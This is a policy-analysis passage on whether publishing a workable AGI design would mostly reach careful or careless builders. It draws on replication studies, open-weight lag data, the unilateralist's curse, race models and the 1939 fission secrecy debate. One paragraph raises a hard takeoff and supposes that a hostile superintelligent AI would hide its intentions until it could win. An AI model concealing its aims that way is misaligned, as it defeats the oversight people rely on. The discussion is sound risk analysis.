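A research paper reports the method that worked and leaves out most of what its authors learned while developing it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes replication as an underspecified problem, in which the reader has to explore to infer the missing details. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code, but failed to reproduce the other 93, more than a third of the total.

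Missing details hinder some developers more than others. Cottier estimated that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks, probably because Meta had more resources and talent. Publishing all of a model's training settings saved an imitator about 8 percent of the computing cost. Disclosing an AGI design with detailed practical advice would therefore help the weaker groups most.

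The know-how is arguably spreading whether or not anyone discloses a design. Engineers change jobs, researchers talk at conferences, and laboratories publish partial results. The range of plausible designs is also narrowing. People who follow the field can list abilities that AI systems still lack, such as pursuing a plan for weeks or learning continually from experience. They can also list likely remedies, such as searchable memory, summaries of earlier work, and regular retraining on what a system has done. Competent engineers in many countries may therefore know roughly what to try, and lack mainly the hardware and the intention to build such a system.

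If this is right, disclosing a design would have a smaller counterfactual effect than its author may think. But a list of likely remedies is far from a working design. Someone has to find the combination that works, which takes many expensive experiments, and readers of a disclosed design could skip most of them.

AI agents could lower the know-how barrier further by doing the engineering themselves. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 recent papers and one attempt at each. The agent had to reproduce the cheapest experiment that still supported the paper's main claim. What it received varied in much the same way as a release of weights, code or a bare design would:

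| What the authors had released | What the agent had to do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper, then train and test it | 15% |

The last row comes closest to a disclosed design. Failed attempts used on average only 29 percent of the computing time allowed, so hardware doesn't explain the failures. The most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which seems like a habit that further training could correct. The test left out the strongest closed models, so it probably understates what the best agents could do in September 2026.

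Falck and colleagues trained an agent, Faraday, to reproduce findings from papers by directing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a coding assistant. For each task, they hid one results figure in a paper and gave the agent an hour and a small share of one chip to reproduce the finding, on a reduced scale if necessary. Faraday did better than GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 working without it on 73 percent of machine-learning tasks, the kind it had trained on. It also did better on 60 percent of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on, though its average lead there was modest, at 6 percent over Claude and 8 percent over GPT-5.5. An AI judge awarded the scores, and Falck and colleagues work for the company that built Faraday, but human experts also preferred Faraday's work where the judge had. If the result holds up, developers can train a machine to fill in what a paper omits.

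All of this evidence comes from small experiments. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports only twelve runs across four papers. No task in *RECLAIM* needed more than an estimated 96 chip-hours, while a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would need about 40,000 times as many. Runs that large have problems that no small experiment reveals, and an agent that can reproduce a conference paper may be no help with them.

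Of the four barriers, know-how is the most plausibly linked to care. People who have trained large models have seen them behave in ways nobody intended, so they may take the danger more seriously. They can also refuse to work on a reckless project, or warn somebody about it. But the link is weak, because knowing how to train a system is different from knowing how to control it. Capable AI agents would weaken it further, since a group that used them would need fewer experienced people and so have fewer who might object.

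### How far open-weight models trail

The delay between the best closed models and open-weight models of similar ability is a more recent measure of how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag varies with the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

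In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and says the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the lag for AI in general at four to eight months, based on outside data.

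These figures don't measure how long it would take to build from a disclosed AGI design. The companies behind the open models generally didn't have their rivals' full designs, so a complete disclosure might let them catch up faster. But they could learn from the outputs of finished closed models, and they already had chips and staff suited to the same kind of system. An untested design would offer no outputs to learn from and might need quite different hardware. Release dates also don't show how long each company had its model before releasing it.

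Astral Codex Ten estimates that open models lag closed ones by about six months, and treats the lag as time to prepare. If the closed models were under control and the open ones dangerous, people could use the closed ones to get ready during those six months. Publishing a design before anyone had built from it would not create this lag. Careful groups would get the design on the same day as everyone else, and would have a head start only if they already had better hardware or more skill.

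A short lag is also very weak evidence of how many groups could follow, because it measures only how soon the fastest one succeeded. The lag could be four months whether three groups or three hundred were able to follow. The leading open models in these comparisons came from a handful of companies that could afford to train them. Thousands of people may download the weights without being able to repeat the training.

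## Which of them would build carefully

Hardware, money and know-how limit who could build from a published AGI design, but we can't tell much from them about who would wait until the system was safe. Nobody has published such a design, so people who write about the question argue from more general beliefs, such as that terrorists are poor engineers or that careful work is slow. Some of these beliefs suggest that a published design would end up mostly with responsible developers, and others that the least careful reader would use it first.

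### Reasons to expect careful builders

The world's many terrorist groups make little use of the information already public about very dangerous technologies. Goertzel and Pitt think this is because people who join such groups can seldom turn published knowledge of an advanced technology into a working machine. If the same is true of AGI, most malicious readers of a published design could not build from it.

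The record of bioterrorism fits this. Astral Codex Ten points out that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. But Goertzel and Pitt admit they can't estimate how strong the effect is. The effect would weaken if AI agents could do the engineering that terrorists can't, and it doesn't apply to a hostile government, which has its own engineers.

A bigger weakness is that the argument is mostly about malice, not carelessness. A skilled engineer may still underestimate the danger or rush to beat a competitor. Suppose 1,000 groups read a design, of which 100 are careful, 890 are careless but mean well, and 10 are malicious. If a lack of skill stops all the malicious groups and nobody else, the share of careful groups among those left rises from 10 percent to 10.1 percent.

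Goertzel and Pitt themselves expect careless builders. They recommend developing AGI soon, together with a theory of its ethics, before there is enough technical infrastructure for people with little concern for ethics to rush ahead by brute force. They also don't trust a closed project to stay under responsible control, since somebody could subvert its leaders or take the design by force, or a member could defect for money or power. These risks are a reason to doubt secrecy, but they don't show that the readers of a public design would be any more careful.

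In an interview quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, the journalist Steven Levy asked Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who were announcing OpenAI, whether a "Dr. Evil" could use their work. Altman answered that most humans are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

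For this to work, most people with a powerful AI must mean well, they must be able to control it, and their AIs together must be strong and quick enough to stop the bad ones. Most people plausibly do mean well, but a well-meaning developer can still be careless. Alexander objected mainly to the assumption of control. He complained that both sides in the interview talked about who would "use" a superhuman AI "as if it were a microwave or something". He wrote that he would celebrate if Dr. Evil had any usable control over the first superintelligence, because that was more than anyone had a right to expect.

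He illustrates the point with a parable in which some worried elites in the 1920s discover an atomic bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T. Unless the maker gets it exactly right, the bomb usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. The elites post instructions to every household in the world so that no one country can monopolise the bomb. Within a week both hemispheres are destroyed, though most of the households presumably meant no harm.

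Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from July 2026, repeats a version of Altman's argument. The companies that signed it concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI against computer systems, so defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to the attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't notice, whereas many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

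More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by August 3. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not signed. Astral Codex Ten quotes Anthropic as supporting open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to keep the US government from banning or limiting open models on safety grounds. Many signatories sell chips, rent out computers or build products on open models, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about how dangerous such models are.

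The letter's argument is strongest for hacking, where a defender who has the attacker's model can look for the same flaws and repair them first. The argument is harder to apply to an AGI design, because outsiders can test a released model straight away but can't test a design until somebody builds the system, or at least a small version of it. Equipping the defenders also doesn't make the builders more careful. The signatories accept that some recipients will misuse open models and rely on the others to limit the damage, which works only if the others can still respond after one failure.

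Bostrom gives a reason to expect that openness would attract people who care about safety. Safety is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it regardless of who does the work. A developer's own staff have private reasons, such as profit, to make its system more effective. Outsiders have fewer such reasons, so those who offer to help are comparatively likely to work on safety. They may also correct the developer's wishful thinking about safety, which can last longer than wishful thinking about the system's abilities. A developer soon finds out if its system can't do a task, but gets much less feedback about whether the system is safe.

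Bostrom then makes an exception for a project that is already exceptionally altruistic and concerned with safety. Newcomers would on average be less conscientious than the people already there, so openness would dilute its efforts. Some volunteers would also rather make the system more effective, because that work is more fun or shows off their skill. He warns that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are, so the exception easily becomes an excuse for secrecy. Someone who has found an AGI design can't easily tell whether the exception applies to them.

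These outsiders contribute to other people's projects, and most of them would never build an AGI themselves. They raise the share of careful builders only if builders use their findings. Those findings could help a group that is careless out of ignorance, but not one that knowingly skips tests. The public-good argument also implies that builders are likely to take less care than the rest of the world would want, because a careful builder puts in all the money and time while most of the benefit goes to other people.

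Builders do have one strong personal reason to be careful, because an uncontrolled AGI could kill them too. Alexander's essay includes a related hope that the smartest AI researchers would all realise the stakes and join the careful side. If they did, the most able developers would also be careful, and the share of careful builders could be high even if most readers of the design were careless.

But fear restrains only builders who believe in the danger, and those who don't are the readiest to start. Even builders who believe in it may hurry. Suppose the first to finish decides the outcome, and a company thinks that hurrying carries a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If it expects a rival to hurry anyway at the same risk, waiting doesn't reduce the danger and lets the rival decide the outcome. If it thinks the rival would run a 30 percent risk, fear of disaster gives it a reason to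 hurry. Alexander suspected that careful people started OpenAI in desperation because they saw less careful teams getting ahead.

Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat was a very conscientious scientist, but a mistaken belief about a rival was enough to change his mind.

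### Reasons to expect careless builders

Alexander imagines a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, who roughly match this report's careful and careless developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test his until he is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and just wants to finish first. He wins any fair race because he can skip years of testing. Dr. Good needs an unfair advantage, such as a better team, and he loses it if he publishes his results. While he is still testing, Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and runs the AI on his own supercomputer. Alexander concludes that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" determine the speed of AI research.

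The argument assumes that safe building takes much longer, that Dr. Amoral needs little besides the plans, and that nobody can step in once he has started. Alexander supports the last assumption by arguing by analogy that a *hard takeoff* is possible, meaning a jump from modest to overwhelming ability too fast for people to respond to. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. People did not invent a vehicle as fast as a human until nineteenth-century Britain, but they built one twice as fast only four years later.

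He accepts that openness makes more sense if progress is slow and control is easy. Developers would then have time to adjust many similar AIs until they cooperated with people, and nobody could become too powerful by owning the only one.

The assumption that Dr. Amoral needs little besides the plans has held up worst, as Alexander now accepts. If hardware is expensive, the most careless person probably can't afford it, and the pace depends on the most careless group that can. That group may be considerably less reckless than that person, but it would still have the advantage of skipping the tests.

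Ilya Sutskever made the argument inside OpenAI in a 2016 email, which Willison (2024) reproduces on his blog. If takeoff was hard and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, he wrote, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe one. The objection that most readers couldn't afford to build doesn't answer this version, because it assumes a developer who already has the hardware. But Sutskever didn't claim that either condition was true, and he still thought that sharing everything was right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. The concern also needn't be limited to unscrupulous developers, since an honest but overconfident one could build the same unsafe machine.

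Bostrom's worry about a large pool of competitors requires only one team willing to proceed without adequate safeguards, and that team need not be unscrupulous. He adds that the larger the pool, the harder it is for everyone in it to agree to hold back. His worry is about the least careful team, so it can be justified even if builders are on average much more careful than other people. It has less force if only three groups can build, because all three might be careful, and they could at least meet to discuss holding back.

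Some people who want even safety research kept private make a different argument. If an interest in safety goes with clear thinking, careful researchers have probably already worked out more of the ideas they need than careless ones have, so publishing those ideas would help the careless more. Suppose a system needs five ideas, and a careful group has four of them while a careless group has two. Publication gives the careful group one new idea and the careless group three, so both groups end up with all five.

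But this happens only because the careless group started out behind. If the careless group had four ideas and the careful group two, publication would help the careful group more. It isn't obvious which group is ahead. People who worry about safety may think more clearly about it, but large companies run more experiments and keep many of the results to themselves. A careful person who has just found the missing piece of an AGI design is ahead, at least on that piece.

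If a workable AGI design is published with evidence, the evidence would persuade readers to build it. A common reply is that most published ideas about AI help nobody, but this is much weaker reassurance about such a design than about an untested proposal. Ideas usually go unused because there are too many of them, and researchers ignore nearly all of them until somebody shows that one works.

### The unilateralist's curse

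Some groups might go ahead even if every group wanted only what was best for the world. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It can arise whenever any one of several people can act alone in a way that affects everybody, because the most optimistic of them acts first.

In their model, an act has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates this value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and have a mean of zero, so nobody is biased towards acting. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, any given person acts with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of the *N* people acts with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

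Suppose the true value is −1, and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Any one person acts only if their error is greater than 1, which has a 16 percent probability.

| Number of independent judges | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The people who go ahead are also a biased sample. The average estimate across everyone who could act is −1, which is correct, but the average among those who do act is about +0.5. If the act is building an AGI, the builders will tend to be the groups that most underestimate the danger, and they will probably also see the least need for tests. This would produce an unfavourable selection correlation between building and care, even without greed or malice.

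The strength of the curse depends on how large the harm is compared with the spread of opinion. If the true value were −2 and the errors stayed the same size, the chance that at least one of ten judges went ahead would fall from 82 to 21 percent. If the errors doubled as well, the chance would return to 82 percent. Opinions about AGI differ enormously even among well-informed people, so the curse could be strong even if the danger were very great.

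However, the model assumes that an act has the same value no matter who performs it, whereas the argument over disclosure is largely about whether an AGI would be safer in some hands than in others. A careful group may correctly judge that its own project would do good even though a careless group's would do harm. The model fits better if the act is switching on an AGI without adequate safeguards. It also fits the decision to publish, because a public design is the same whoever published it. If several people have independently found a design, the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to reveal it.

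People who know about the curse can also correct for it. A LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse does not apply to every kind of agent. A similar problem occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A sensible bidder therefore estimates what the prize is probably worth if everyone else has valued it less, and bids lower. A group deciding whether to build could likewise ask what it should believe if every other group able to build had considered the project and declined.

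Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such a group should be if the true values of possible acts are centred on zero and vary as much as the judges' errors do. Each of two judges should act only on an estimate above 0.54, rather than above zero, and each of four only on one above 1. If an act is worth −1, this higher bar lowers the chance that at least one of four judges goes ahead from 50 to 9 percent. A good act is still likely to go ahead, with a 94 percent chance if it is worth +1. But each judge has to know roughly how many others there are, and all of them have to reason the same way, which an overconfident developer is unlikely to do.

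The other remedies rely on talking or on deferring to someone else. The judges could share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, but they might not know who the others are, and they might still disagree after talking. They might also disagree about whether to share the information at all. Someone who described a design to every possible builder, to ask whether anyone should build from it, would already have disclosed it.

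Alternatively, each judge could keep their own opinion but leave the decision to the group. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would help, because the most optimistic person would no longer decide automatically. A majority vote is better. If five people vote on an act worth −1, a majority favours it only 3 percent of the time, whereas at least one of the five would go ahead alone 58 percent of the time. People who can't communicate could each imagine such a vote and act only if they expected to win it.

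In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. A moratorium on AGI may be harder to arrange because rival companies and governments would have to join. Following national law isn't enough if laws differ, because the most optimistic nation can allow what the others forbid.

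Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't perform an act because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. A vote among those who can act excludes them, so it favours enthusiasts. Similarly, some cautious people who could have assembled the money, staff and computers to build an AGI presumably chose not to. The groups able to build one may therefore be less cautious than the public, even before any of them decides whether to do so.

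These remedies also lower the careful share of builders if only careful groups adopt them. Suppose ten careful and ten careless groups would build from a design, and eight of the careful ones hold back out of respect for the others' judgement. The careful share falls from 50 percent to 17 percent, while all ten careless groups still build. If the outcome depends on the weakest link, the eight still do some good by removing the small risk that each would have added. If the first to finish decides everything, they may have let a less careful group finish first.

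Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history gives their advice only mixed support, because much progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the people able to leak them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars used to defer too much to authority, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Modern science rewards originality and being first, so it needs that push less. Developers of AGI have even more to gain from being first.

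### How a race changes the amount of care

The curse assumes that people misjudge the danger. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, *Racing to the Precipice*, developers know how dangerous their work is and still cut corners to win. A simple version of the model can show how the risk changes with the number of teams, how hostile they are to each other and what information they have.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to μ (mu) with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of precaution *s* from 0 to 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. If *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins, and if it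 is 1, they find a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the cut gains it *e* × *s* × *x*/μ. But it wins with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is then less safe by *x*, which costs it *x*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

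*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

If this is more than 1, they take every precaution. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With five teams and μ = 1, that chance is zero if enmity is 0.2, 60 percent if enmity is 0.5, and 80 percent if enmity is 1.

If every team knows its own capability but not the others', a team with capability *c* chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams then take more care, because they can do so and still be competitive. This favourable correlation between ability and care arises even though all the teams want exactly the same things.

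If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap *g* between the two strongest teams matters. To overtake a leader who takes precautions *s*, the second team would have to cut its own precautions to just below *s* − *g*. It would rather do this than lose if *s* − *g* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, if *s* is greater than *g*/*e*. So the leader can take precautions of at most *g*/*e* without being overtaken. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and enmity *e* is 0.5, it takes precautions of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

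Averaged over many races with μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

In every column, the race is more dangerous with more teams and safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Bostrom cites the original model for a similar finding, that greater openness about capabilities would be expected to worsen the race even if it revealed nothing about how to build an AI. In the simple version, this is clearly true for teams that start out not knowing any team's capability. For teams that already know their own, learning the others' can raise or lower the risk, depending on μ and *e*.

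Publishing an AGI design would probably increase the number of teams and reduce μ, since teams with the same algorithms would differ less in capability. If there were two teams before publication, with μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, and neither knew its own or the other's capability, the chance of disaster would be zero. If publication increased the number of teams to five and reduced μ to 0.5, the chance would rise to 80 percent. The stronger teams would also lose much of the advantage that let them take more care.

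Sharing might make developers friendlier, as Bostrom suggests, particularly if they expected to benefit from AGI no matter who built it. But publishing a design doesn't by itself guarantee the losers any share of the winner's gains, and in this example enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 to bring the risk back to zero.

The percentages depend on invented inputs, and the model leaves out regulators, alliances and honest mistakes about the danger. It also assumes that the first team to finish decides everything. Still, it shows that an estimate of the share of careful developers made before a design is published could be wrong afterwards, because the same developers may take every precaution in a two-team race and very few in a five-team one.

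### What the two sides disagree about

The arguments on both sides depend on how much slower safe building is and on whether the world could contain one failure.

Nobody has measured how much longer it takes to build an AGI safely. Bostrom suggests that safety might take six months' extra work, or that a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, but both figures are only illustrations. If the delay were two weeks, a careful group with slightly better hardware could still win, and Dr. Amoral would gain little by skipping the tests. If a safe AI did run a hundred times slower, a careful group would need about a hundred times as much computing power to keep up with a careless one. Hardly any group could have that much more than its rivals, so the careful groups would need to be well ahead before the design was published.

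Altman's argument and the open letter both depend on containment, and Alexander has moved some way towards them. In Astral Codex Ten, he says he is neutral about open weights because he expects small disasters before large ones. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and he thinks a government would panic and impose bans after the first couple of deaths. He acknowledges that AI might improve so quickly that no attack happens in between. He also makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that turns against people, since it would try to hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

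A published AGI design may be closer to Alexander's exception than to his general rule. Open-weight models have improved step by step, so people have had some chance to see each new danger while it was still small. The first group to build from a complete design might go straight from an ordinary AI to an AGI, giving others little warning from smaller accidents. There would be more warning if early versions worked badly or needed years of training and repair.

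Someone who thinks safe building is nearly as fast as unsafe building, and that the world could contain a failure, can accept publication even if quite a few builders would be careless. But if they think safe building is much slower and one failure would be final, they should refuse to publish even if 95 percent of builders would be careful. If safe building is slow but failures can be contained, careless groups would probably cause the first accidents, and careful groups might still have time to learn from those accidents.

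## Estimating without past cases

Nobody has disclosed a workable AGI design, so there are no past cases to show whether 95 percent, 50 percent or 5 percent of the developers who built from one would be careful. An insurer, by contrast, can predict how many of its drivers will crash next year because it knows how many crashed last year.

Statisticians who know little about a proportion start from a *prior*, which sets out how likely they think each possible value is before they see any evidence. A convenient prior for a proportion is the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It works roughly as though the person had already seen *a* careful replicators and *b* careless ones. If *n* real replicators then appear and *s* of them are careful, the estimated chance that the next one is careful is

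(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

With no cases, *s* and *n* are both zero, so the formula gives *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is what the person assumed at the start.

| Prior | Estimate with no cases | After one careful replicator | After one careless replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

After seeing the same careful replicator, the pessimist in the top row and the optimist in the bottom row are still 73 percentage points apart. Their estimates differ by 8/(10 + *n*) after *n* cases, whatever those cases show, so they would need 70 cases to come within 10 points of each other. If they held their opinions more firmly, each case would change their estimates less. For example, Beta(10, 90) has the same average as Beta(1, 9), but one careful replicator raises that average only from 10 to 11 percent.

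Beta(1, 1) is only one way to represent ignorance, and other ways can give very different answers. It treats every careful share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, so the share averages 50 percent and the chance that twenty replicators are all careful is 5 percent. Someone could just as well treat every value of that chance as equally likely. The chance would then average 50 percent, which implies an average careful share of 95 percent.

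Even a long run of careful replicators would give limited comfort if one careless group is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose twenty replicators have appeared and all were careful. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the chance that the next is careful is 21/22, or 95 percent. If it is, the chance for the one after rises to 22/23, and so on up to 40/41. The product of these twenty fractions is 21/41, so the chance that the next twenty are all careful is only 51 percent. For that chance to reach 90 percent, the initial run would have to be 179 careful replicators instead of twenty.

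### What the first few cases could show

These calculations assume that someone can tell which replicators were careful, and that future replicators will resemble past ones. Neither would be easy to establish for an AGI design.

Who replicates an AGI design depends on what the discloser reveals and to whom. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. A scientific insight mostly helps very capable groups that had nearly reached it themselves, while code and trained weights mostly help weaker or poorer ones. An outline of an AGI design might therefore produce six replicators, five of them careful (83 percent), while the same outline with working code might produce sixty, twenty of them careful (33 percent).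 The careful share observed after a private briefing would be a poor guide to the share after full publication.

Asking developers whether they would be careful doesn't help much, because a careless developer can easily say yes. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If every careful developer and nine in ten careless ones would promise to wait until their systems are safe, a promise raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50 percent to only 53 percent. An action that loses the developer money is better evidence. If six in ten careful developers would delay a profitable product for safety testing, but only one in ten careless developers would, a delay raises the probability from 50 percent to 86 percent. But a developer that gave up half a year's profit on a product might still refuse to give up the lead in a race for AGI.

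Observers might have to judge care by results, which are a poor guide. An earlier example gave a careless group a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careful group a 1 percent chance. Suppose five groups build from the design and none causes a disaster. If an observer began by thinking the groups were equally likely to be all careful or all careless, the probability that they were all careful would rise only to 62 percent, because five careless groups would all avoid disaster 59 percent of the time.

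A disaster could also end the series of observations. If a careless replicator were certain to cause human extinction, any record that people could read would contain only careful replicators. What those readers should conclude is disputable. If the careful share were 50 percent, the chance that ten replicators would all be careful would be 1 in 1,024, so the readers might take their own survival as evidence that the share is higher. Or they might reason that they could never have observed anything else, and so have learned nothing. Either way, the strongest evidence against optimism, a careless replicator, would come too late to use.

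Developers have copied existing AI systems many times, but those systems were weaker than an AGI, so the copies are only partial precedents. One way to use them is to count each as a fraction of an AGI case. Suppose 30 of 100 earlier developers were careful, and the prior is Beta(1, 1). The estimated share of careful developers is 30 percent if each old case counts in full, 33 percent if each counts as a tenth, and 43 percent if each counts as a hundredth. The choice of fraction is a guess. Discounting also corrects only for the old cases being less informative, and they may be misleading as well. A company that skips tests on a chatbot because little can go wrong might test an AGI thoroughly. Another might test its chatbot because the tests take a week, but skip an AGI's tests if they would take two years.

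When a field has no past cases to count, people use cases from other fields. Physicists in 1939, finders of software flaws and flu researchers in 2011 all had to decide whether to publish knowledge that others could use to do harm. The relevant facts about each decision are who could use the knowledge, who did, whether people could use it for protection without also making harm easier, and how people judged the result afterwards.

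### Fission research in 1939

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, the splitting might spread in a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Szilard tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

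Leo Szilard's colleague Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction unlikely and dismissed the idea with "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking every precaution. Both lacked evidence, but they started from different priors.

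On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris. He warned of bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. No cable came for weeks. In March the French team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

Szilard's friends then made a fuller proposal. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and an American group in Washington agreed to withhold its future results. Joliot refused, and on 22 April his team published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons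 (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

The French had several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team thought bombs were many years away and nuclear power much closer, and feared losing credit and funding if others published first. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. A news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already made the same discovery, which made secrecy look pointless. In a letter to Szilard that April, Joliot accepted an accord in principle but said it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

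This argument for publishing uses weakest-link reasoning. It depends on how many laboratories were working on the problem, and Joliot seems to have overestimated the number. The French believed that scientists everywhere were working on it, but according to Weart, only Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia University was doing a similar experiment. That group had agreed to withhold its own results, but when the French published, it concluded that secrecy was hopeless and published too.

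Only a government could pay for a bomb, and Weart credits the April paper with setting off official research programmes in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Two or three programmes are too few to give a useful frequency, and they don't fit neatly into careful and careless. The main fear was that a government would build a working bomb and drop it on a city, so the case is better evidence about deliberate harm than about developers who lose control of a system through haste.

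Physicists couldn't easily separate the protective uses of nuclear knowledge from the harmful ones. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter. They acknowledge that a country with its own bombs may deter an attack.

Secrecy worked better a year later. In 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down and sustain a chain reaction. Fermi objected angrily to withholding the result but gave way when the senior physicist at Columbia asked him to. German scientists measured the same thing, wrongly decided that carbon absorbed too much, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could make the element now called plutonium. Two physicists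 at Berkeley still published the first step of that process in June, because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Their paper provoked protests from as far away as Britain. By then the physicist Gregory Breit was setting up a committee that soon stopped American journals from printing sensitive work on fission.

Weart thinks the 1939 attempt "failed disastrously" but that late secrecy was far better than none. He also thinks the later success depended on an extraordinary coincidence, since the discovery came just as a world war was starting. Someone deciding whether to publish an AGI design could cite 1939 as evidence that publication starts dangerous programmes, or 1940 as evidence that scientists can keep a secret when they are frightened enough. But neither year involved a complete design, because the bomb needed a series of discoveries and each paper supplied only one.

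### Flaws in software

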